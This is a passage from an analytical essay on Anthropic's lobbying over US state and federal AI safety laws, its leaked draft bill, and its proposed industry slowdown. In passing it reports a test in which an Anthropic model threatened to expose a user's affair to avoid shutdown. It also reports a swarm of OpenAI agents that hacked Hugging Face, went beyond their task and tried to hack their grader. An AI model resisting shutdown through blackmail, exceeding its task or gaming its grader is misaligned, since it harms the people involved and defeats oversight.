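Amodei says he concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company supported it or was neutral. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as large, and all the large companies loathed the bill. To find a compromise, he spent hours a day for several weeks reading the bill, asking other companies about their objections and studying how regulation had worked in other industries. He drafted several alternative designs, discussed them with the bill's proponents and wrote most of the July letter himself. Anthropic then tried to soften the industry's opposition and,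 he thinks, nearly succeeded. But the other companies decided the amended bill was still too strict, and Anthropic felt it could not concede more and still call the bill worthwhile. It sent its cautious letter, and he called the governor to repeat its position.

The public record supports the outline of Amodei's account. The July letter contains a complete alternative design, Wiener changed the bill partly in response, and the August letter is cautiously favourable. Newsom vetoed the milder version, so he would presumably have vetoed the original too. Amodei's word is the only evidence for the private parts of the story, including the call to Newsom and what he describes as mafia-like threats from an investor who wanted Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

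His 2026 post makes the amendments sound more tactical than they did at the time, and could leave readers thinking that Anthropic wanted a stricter law and compromised only to save it. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic did argue that inessential provisions were reducing support for the bill. But it also said that pre-harm enforcement was a bad idea in itself, because the state might well enforce the wrong precautions. On enforcement, at least, the letter shows that Anthropic preferred the weaker rule.

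The compromise also failed when Newsom vetoed the bill. The reasons he gave had little to do with the provisions Anthropic had removed, and his main complaint was about a size threshold that Anthropic had wanted to keep. A veto message may not give all of a governor's reasons, though, so Amodei could still be right that the large companies' opposition was decisive.

The bill's supporters gave a different account. Calvin presented the amendments as the result of "productive conversations" with companies, academics and open-source developers, and did not single out Anthropic. Economic Security California Action celebrated the Assembly vote as a defeat for Big Tech in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). Amodei blames some safety advocates for pushing too strong a bill and turning it into a partisan fight, which he thinks helped form the coalition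 that opposed regulation over the next two years.

Critics often leave out part of this history. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. This is a fair description of Anthropic's position on SB 1047 in July 2024, but it omits the August letter, in which Anthropic narrowly favoured the amended bill.

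### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend a better approach. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener based the main part of his next bill, the transparency law SB 53, on their advice.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must

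- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, including a summary of their risk assessments;
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

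Developers must not punish employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger, and large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

SB 53 closely resembles the proposal in Anthropic's 2024 letter. Companies decide what their frameworks contain, the state can punish them for dishonesty before any harm occurs, and there is no Frontier Model Division. The 15-day deadline is also the one Anthropic had requested. The main omission is the liability clause, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal in 2024. SB 53 was only the first part of an adequate law by the standard Anthropic had described to Newsom.

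Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, arguing that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Amodei repeated this argument in his October statement. The company also said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. The endorsement came too late to affect the bill's text, because legislators had made their last changes on 5 September, when they removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. It might still have helped the bill with wavering legislators or with the governor. The legislature passed the bill on 13 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

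Any influence Anthropic had on SB 53 came earlier. Amodei said in 2025 that the company had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. In his December 2026 post, he adds that Anthropic had written a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill, and that Wiener weakened the text to get at least one other large AI company to take a neutral position. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, agrees that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, and says they traded away safety and liability provisions. It is much less clear which company asked for which cut. Anthropic could partly answer this by publishing its draft.

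### New York and Illinois

Two Democratic legislators, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both chambers passed it in June 2025. Clark criticized it that month as too broad and a risk to smaller companies, and said Anthropic had no official position. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

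*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that industry heavily influenced these negotiations, which removed a requirement for outside audits. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped pass. That seems generous given what Clark said about the bill when the legislature passed it, although the company welcomed the final version.

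The case that Anthropic influenced legislation is much stronger in Illinois. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech. In a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats, Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said the company was proud to be "the first AI lab to support this bill". Amodei now says that Anthropic played a key role in the law, which he considers the strongest of its kind in the country.

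*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 315 adds an annual independent third-party audit to the duties that California and New York impose. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The company decides what the framework contains, so a company with a weak one could pass. According to Latham & Watkins, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

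OpenAI supported the bill too, and the Illinois House passed it 110 to 0, the Daily Herald reported. The unanimous vote makes it hard to argue that one company's lobbying decided the result, though lobbying can matter more while legislators are still writing a bill. OpenAI is Anthropic's biggest rival, so its support also weakens the idea that Anthropic used the bill to burden its rivals. Other technology companies opposed the bill, according to the NYU center.

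### Massachusetts and four Republican-led states

Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides on AI legislation in Massachusetts. State Senator Barry Finegold proposed rules for frontier models in January 2025 in *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*. In 2026, senators attached AI rules to a much larger economic development bill. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the Senate's version would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of their models every four months.

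The Massachusetts bill is much more demanding than the Illinois audit, because the evaluators would examine the models themselves. Google and OpenAI opposed it. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote in August to Finegold and the legislators negotiating the bill, asking them to copy Illinois instead.

Anthropic also tried to show legislators that voters were worried. It paid for a MassINC Polling Group poll of 1,264 registered voters. The pollster's summary, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), reported that voters "fear potential catastrophic impacts" if AI develops without government oversight, and that they broadly supported the proposed rules. The pollster planned to release the summary on 20 July. The Senate passed the economic development bill just after midnight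 on 24 July, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

This is about as close as the state record comes to the conduct Sacks described, a company using public fear to support regulation. It is also ordinary lobbying, since interest groups routinely commission polls and Finegold had filed his proposal eighteen months earlier. The poll cannot show whether the fear was exaggerated or whether it changed any senator's vote.

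The Massachusetts position is harder to explain as corrosive capture than the 2024 letter, because Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than its main competitors would accept. Google and OpenAI can afford evaluators at least as easily as Anthropic can. To call this an attempt to raise rivals' costs, an accuser would need to explain why frequent evaluations would hurt those companies more, for example because Anthropic already worked that way. In September, negotiators from the two chambers still had to decide whether to keep the provision.

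Amodei says that Anthropic also promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana, all of which have Republican-controlled legislatures. He does not identify the bills or describe what Anthropic did for them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October report by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, lists only California, New York and Illinois as having frontier AI laws. Anthropic's effort in Republican states does not fit well with Sacks's 2025 claim that it was working through "Blue states like California", although most of this lobbying seems to have happened after he wrote that.

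### Was Anthropic "principally responsible"?

Sacks's claim was about state AI regulation in general, nearly all of which is unrelated to frontier safety. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that all 50 states considered AI bills in 2025 and 38 adopted around 100 measures. Only two of the year's new laws, SB 53 and RAISE, set safety rules for frontier developers, and Hochul had not yet signed RAISE when Sacks wrote. Most of the others dealt with matters such as deepfakes, chatbots, and the use of AI by employers and government agencies.

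The wave of state AI laws had also begun before Anthropic endorsed anything. Newsom said in his 2024 veto message that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. Colorado had passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination that May. If these laws made up the frenzy, Anthropic was at most a minor cause.

Sacks has a better case if he meant only frontier safety bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives five examples, from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. But elected legislators introduced these bills, often with early help from safety groups rather than from Anthropic. LAist reported that Wiener said he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had regulated AI safety. Anthropic's main effect on that bill was to weaken it.

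Fear of catastrophe played a part in the debate over SB 1047. The Assembly committee began its analysis of the bill with a warning about "human extinction" from an open letter by current and former AI company employees, whom the committee identified as people from OpenAI. Legislators who wanted alarming statements about AI had many sources besides Anthropic.

Anthropic seems to have influenced the content of frontier AI laws more than their number. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one template. Its central idea, a published safety plan whose contents the company chooses, is also central to Anthropic's July 2024 letter. Anthropic is not solely responsible for this approach. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written similar plans voluntarily, SB 1047 already required a written protocol, and Newsom's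 experts recommended transparency. Still, this is where Anthropic seems to have influenced state law, and the resulting rules are lighter than the ones Wiener first proposed.

Anthropic has described its influence on state AI laws differently to different audiences. In October 2025, when Amodei was trying to calm the White House, he described SB 53 as a modest law that the company had merely supported. In December 2026, responding to a safety advocate who thought Anthropic had done too little, he claimed that the company had played a key role in Illinois and a part in bills in five more states. He also suggested that this lobbying was one reason parts of the government had been hostile to Anthropic. The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because much of the work took place between them, but Amodei had a reason to play down the company's influence in the first and to play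 it up in the second.

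## Anthropic's positions on federal AI law

Congress can override state AI laws, so it could undo Anthropic's wins and losses in the states. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Over the next year and a half, Anthropic opposed this moratorium, proposed increasingly strict federal rules, and then circulated a draft bill that many AI safety advocates thought far too weak.

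### The moratorium and later attempts at preemption

Amodei criticized the moratorium in a *New York Times* guest essay on 5 June 2025. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he urged lawmakers to write transparency rules instead of freezing state regulation, and described an internal test of Anthropic's newest model. In the test, the model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair unless the user cancelled plans to shut it down. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that it would leave the country with neither state nor national rules.

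He did not object to preemption as such. He wrote that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws once Congress adopted one.

On 1 July the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium. By then 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to it, so Amodei's essay was one of many objections. The essay is evidence against corrosive capture but not against entry-barrier capture, since a company hoping for strict state laws would also have opposed the moratorium.

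In December 2025, after Republicans failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override the state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress to pass the federal one.

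On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 10 June, Anthropic published its own proposal. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that the company asked Congress not to preempt state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks.

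### From disclosure to outside testing

Anthropic's federal proposals started with disclosure. In July 2025 the company proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and describe how they tested each new model, with penalties for lying. The government would not judge whether a model was safe. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed two months later, had much the same design.

The June 2026 proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, goes much further. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies it would cover.

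These developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. They would also hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, then publish its own assessment of the risks.

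Anthropic recognised that companies might hire the least demanding evaluator, a practice it called "evaluator shopping". It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes were high. It also recommended looking into licences for evaluators and a common fund to pay them.

The framework is less definite about blocking a model. It offers lawmakers several options and says they could begin with a "lighter-touch" one. Under the main option, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator, or denied the evaluator enough time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers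 could require the agency to go to court and forbid it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the framework, compares the framework's approach to aviation regulation by the Federal Aviation Administration. He writes that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. The comparison makes the framework sound stricter than it is. A manufacturer needs the agency's certificate before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft. Anthropic's framework would let a developer release a model without anyone's approval, though it would give the government ways to intervene. Sacks's later phrase "a DMV for AI" fits Amodei's analogy better than it fits the proposal.

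Amodei gives two reasons for not asking for this sooner. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless work and missed the worst dangers. He says Anthropic had learned this from its Responsible Scaling Policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could take 95 percent of the effort. The second reason was political. Most policymakers saw AI as something like the latest consumer app, and transparency laws "felt like all that was possible".

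Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ended the uncertainty. According to the company's summary of his proposals, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei thought that dangerous biological capabilities might come soon, and that AI systems acting outside human control might follow not long after.

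An accuser can point out that Anthropic was citing its own product as proof of the danger. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would revive claims that the company wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Amodei also wrote that a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI had made policymakers unusually willing to act, which recalls Clark's remark about crises and air cover. But Anthropic had told Governor Newsom in 2024 roughly when it might adopt the new position, so the position is harder to call opportunistic.

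### The leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 37-page text as visibly unfinished. The draft, last edited on 29 September, had no sponsor, an empty "Findings" section, and brackets or blanks in place of the penalty amounts.

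The draft does not mention Anthropic, but a company spokesperson confirmed its origin. The spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the June framework and consisted of "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The draft would make the Department of Commerce the regulator of frontier AI. The largest developers would publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents, and have outside evaluators examine their models every 180 days. Blocking a model would take several steps:

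1. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk must tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
2. Commerce must petition a federal court in Washington and make its own detailed case against the model.
3. It must show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.
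4. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. It can suspend the model for 45 days at first.

Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own qualifications. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. States could no longer make their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, but would keep their laws on matters such as child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

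The spokesperson's claim that this represented the June framework is only partly true. The framework had suggested court enforcement and some preemption. But it would have allowed a model to be blocked over a "significant" risk or a missing evaluation, while the draft requires an imminent risk. The draft also omits the licensing of evaluators, which Anthropic had wanted the government to explore. The framework had also said that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, a test that Anthropic's own draft did not meet.

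### How the draft compares with the FRONTIER Act

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, taking it from their broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day.

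The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office make a detailed comparison possible.

| Provision | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Evaluators register and certify themselves | Evaluators need a licence from Commerce, which must revoke it if they fall short |
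| Frequency of evaluations | Every 180 days | At least every six months |
| Payment by developers | Allowed if it does not depend on the results | Allowed on the same condition for yearly compliance audits; Commerce writes conflict-of-interest rules for licensed evaluators |
| Harm that justifies a block | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Sources of that harm | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control | Also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acts such as theft or assault by a model without human oversight |
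| Who can block a model | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review |
| Length of a block | 45 days at first | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
| Power to set standards later | None for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model | Commerce sets minimum requirements for evaluators and safety frameworks |
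| State law | No state rules on disclosure, evaluation or incident reporting, and no state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | No new state rules on disclosure, auditing or incident reporting |

The two bills therefore share some of the features that news reports emphasised, including the casualty threshold, most of the preemption, and developers paying the people who check them. They differ most in how they handle emergencies. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce take a model offline before the Secretary has to justify the order at an expedited hearing, whereas Anthropic's draft requires Commerce to win in court first.

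Anthropic's draft is stricter than the FRONTIER Act in a few places. Its compute threshold is one-tenth of the Act's. The Act requires licensed evaluators only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would be exempt from that requirement but would probably need an evaluator under Anthropic's draft.

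The FRONTIER Act also has weaknesses. It accepts a developer's precautions if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to judgment. Officials can raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even though the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many duties that the bill gives to an office it hardly establishes.

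### The critics and Cimino's replies

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on X to the criticism within a few days of the leak. He defended the draft's general approach, conceded that parts of it needed work, and promised to revise the section on preemption.

Shakeel Hashim (2026), of the AI policy publication Transformer, objected to the bill as a whole. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, he argued that it read like business interests winning out over safety. The bill would override state laws and prevent Commerce from setting standards later, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim found this indefensible from a company that expects AI to advance so quickly. He also thought the timing was bad, because a summer of incidents with out-of-control AI systems had made stronger laws more achievable than they were when Obernolte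 and Trahan wrote their bill.

Cimino answered that congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework might look like as a bill. He said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped would become law, and that some ideas, such as Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development, were still too new to write into a bill. That explains why the draft omits the newest ideas, but not why Commerce could never update the standards, since lawmakers routinely give agencies that power and Anthropic's own framework had suggested doing so.

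Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, focused on the evaluators, arguing that without licences or standards they would compete to offer developers "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned about this evaluator shopping four months earlier. Cimino came closest to replying when he commented on state law, saying a revised text would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators. That would help if states set good standards, but the federal law would still have none.

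Nathan Calvin, who had helped promote SB 1047 and was now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. Judges normally weigh both sides before granting an emergency order, so a court might consider the danger anyway, but a law that listed only one side would give the developer's lawyers a useful argument. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model, because it took the power to suspend such models away from state courts and legislatures.

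Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces or chemicals. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He added that the revised text would make it clearer that states could regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model.

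He also said the bill would not replace the federal government's national security powers or export controls. An export control directive from the administration had already led Anthropic to take two models offline. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft bars any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model. Both statements could be true if the bar applies only to suspensions over catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act's similar clause does, but the final wording would need to settle this.

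The comparison with workplace safety did not persuade Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who also analysed Anthropic's stock market filing. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that dangerous workplaces involve ordinary amounts of harm, whereas losing control of a powerful AI system might be permanent. He noted that even workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted a formal process in which the government could take a model down first and the developer could quickly challenge the order in court. He also worried that the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator chosen by the developer.

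Mowshowitz also thought the casualty and damage thresholds were too high. Cimino replied that the thresholds came directly from California law and did not free companies from liability, but agreed that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Anthropic had followed the existing standard, as the FRONTIER Act does. Mowshowitz accepted that the thresholds had always been a compromise, but argued that the balance of power had shifted since legislators chose them.

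Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and explained that it was included because some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not restrict regulation. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard". Mowshowitz replied that this draft was not such a standard. Amodei's 2025 essay does not fit Cimino's account well either, because Amodei was then willing to let a standard that required only transparency replace state laws.

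### Capture, compromise or carelessness

Amodei gave his own explanation on 7 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach. He said his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document and had made the preemption language too broad, and that he had not read the text. He also said Anthropic's position on regulation was unchanged, and promised to take part personally in lobbying over the coming months.

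Poor execution plausibly explains the preemption clause, since the draft was unfinished and the clause conflicted with a policy Anthropic had published in June. Still, a chief executive who calls AI regulation urgent had not read the bill his company was showing to Congress, which is embarrassing, and a spokesperson had vouched for the bill's policies when it leaked. Carelessness is a much weaker explanation for how the draft would block a model, because the June framework had already suggested court enforcement and limits on an agency's discretion, and Cimino defended the role of the courts after the leak.

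Ordinary compromise explains some of the rest. Preemption may be necessary to win Republican votes, and the FRONTIER Act includes it too. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed while more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, had become law. The FRONTIER Act also looked unlikely to pass soon. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who thought that only a Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance before 2027. But three Republicans had already backed licensed evaluators and emergency orders from the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave up both in a draft meant to show what it wanted, before anyone is known to have demanded that it do so.

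That makes corrosive capture a serious possibility. The draft would replace state laws with a federal one that no agency could strengthen, and it would protect developers from sudden orders to withdraw their products. But it is incomplete proof of capture, because nobody has introduced it in Congress, so it has not changed policy, and there was no federal law on frontier safety for it to weaken. The evaluations and security measures in the draft would also cost Anthropic money. Entry-barrier capture fits the draft less well, since the clauses that critics disliked most would help every frontier developer, including Anthropic's rivals.

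Hashim and Mowshowitz suggest a simpler motive, that Anthropic feared the government would use such powers against it. Hashim attributes this fear to how the Trump administration treated the company. That probably contributed, but Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 shows that it distrusted regulators before then. The public also has an interest in stopping officials from shutting down a company out of spite, so a safeguard against abuse is not capture simply because Anthropic benefits from it.

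The FRONTIER Act shows that a bill can protect developers in other ways, with orders that expire, a burden of proof on the Secretary, and quick court review. Anthropic's draft went further and also left the evaluators without standards, which does nothing to protect the company from a hostile president. If the revised bill restores those standards, Amodei's account of a drafting mistake will be easier to believe.

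## The proposed slowdown and the cartel charge

On 12 September 2026, about a month before Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Amodei called on the whole AI industry to slow down. He set out his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The plan drew a new accusation, that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be forming a cartel.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei calls his proposal pacing, meaning deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology in bacteria.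 Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

Two developments persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. They did little damage, but he worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet. He says milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

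He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
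3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei compares it to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it the same day. The second step caused the legal trouble.

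### The November sequel

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Amodei also wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both passages with approval. Amodei's proposals restored the licensed evaluators and much of the state power that Anthropic's leaked draft had left out.

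The speed limit, the newest idea, would require a company that trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future ones. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. He wanted a line somewhere between routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, and systems that build their own successors with no human understanding of the process. As he describes it, the wait restricts research but not sales, so a company could presumably earn money from the new model in the meantime.

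Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if the safety work is not good enough by January.

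### From capture to cartel

A cartel is an agreement among competitors to limit output, fix prices or otherwise stop competing, and unlike regulatory capture, it does not require a government. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids such agreements, but companies may generally lobby together, even for rules that would hurt competition. A slowdown that Congress imposed at their request could therefore be regulatory capture and still be legal, while competitors who privately agreed to the same slowdown might break the law.

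Amodei's second step resembles a cartel in some ways, because each company would hold back on condition that its rivals did too. Lawfare quotes an earlier statement in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Stigler, who studied cartels as well as regulation, thought their main difficulty was catching members who cheated. Embedded evaluators could solve that problem. But an honest safety agreement would need the same conditional promises and checks, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so the two cannot be told apart by their form.

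Amodei saw the legal risk and wrote that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

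A waiver could be narrow or broad. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would protect only the sharing of information about threats. It would not let companies agree on when to train their next models. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. If so, the industry was asking for much more than the narrow waiver Amodei had described.

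### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

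The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They treat Amodei's talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

This evidence shows that Amodei proposed coordination and that Altman welcomed it, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone agreed to a particular limit. Altman's clearest promise was to admit evaluators, which does not in itself slow anything down. A company might also ask for a waiver because it wants to obey the law. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes joint work already under way, though joint safety work need not include a promise to slow down. By early December 2026, the press had reported no ruling in the case.

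### What antitrust experts thought of a waiver

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether competitors who slow AI for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

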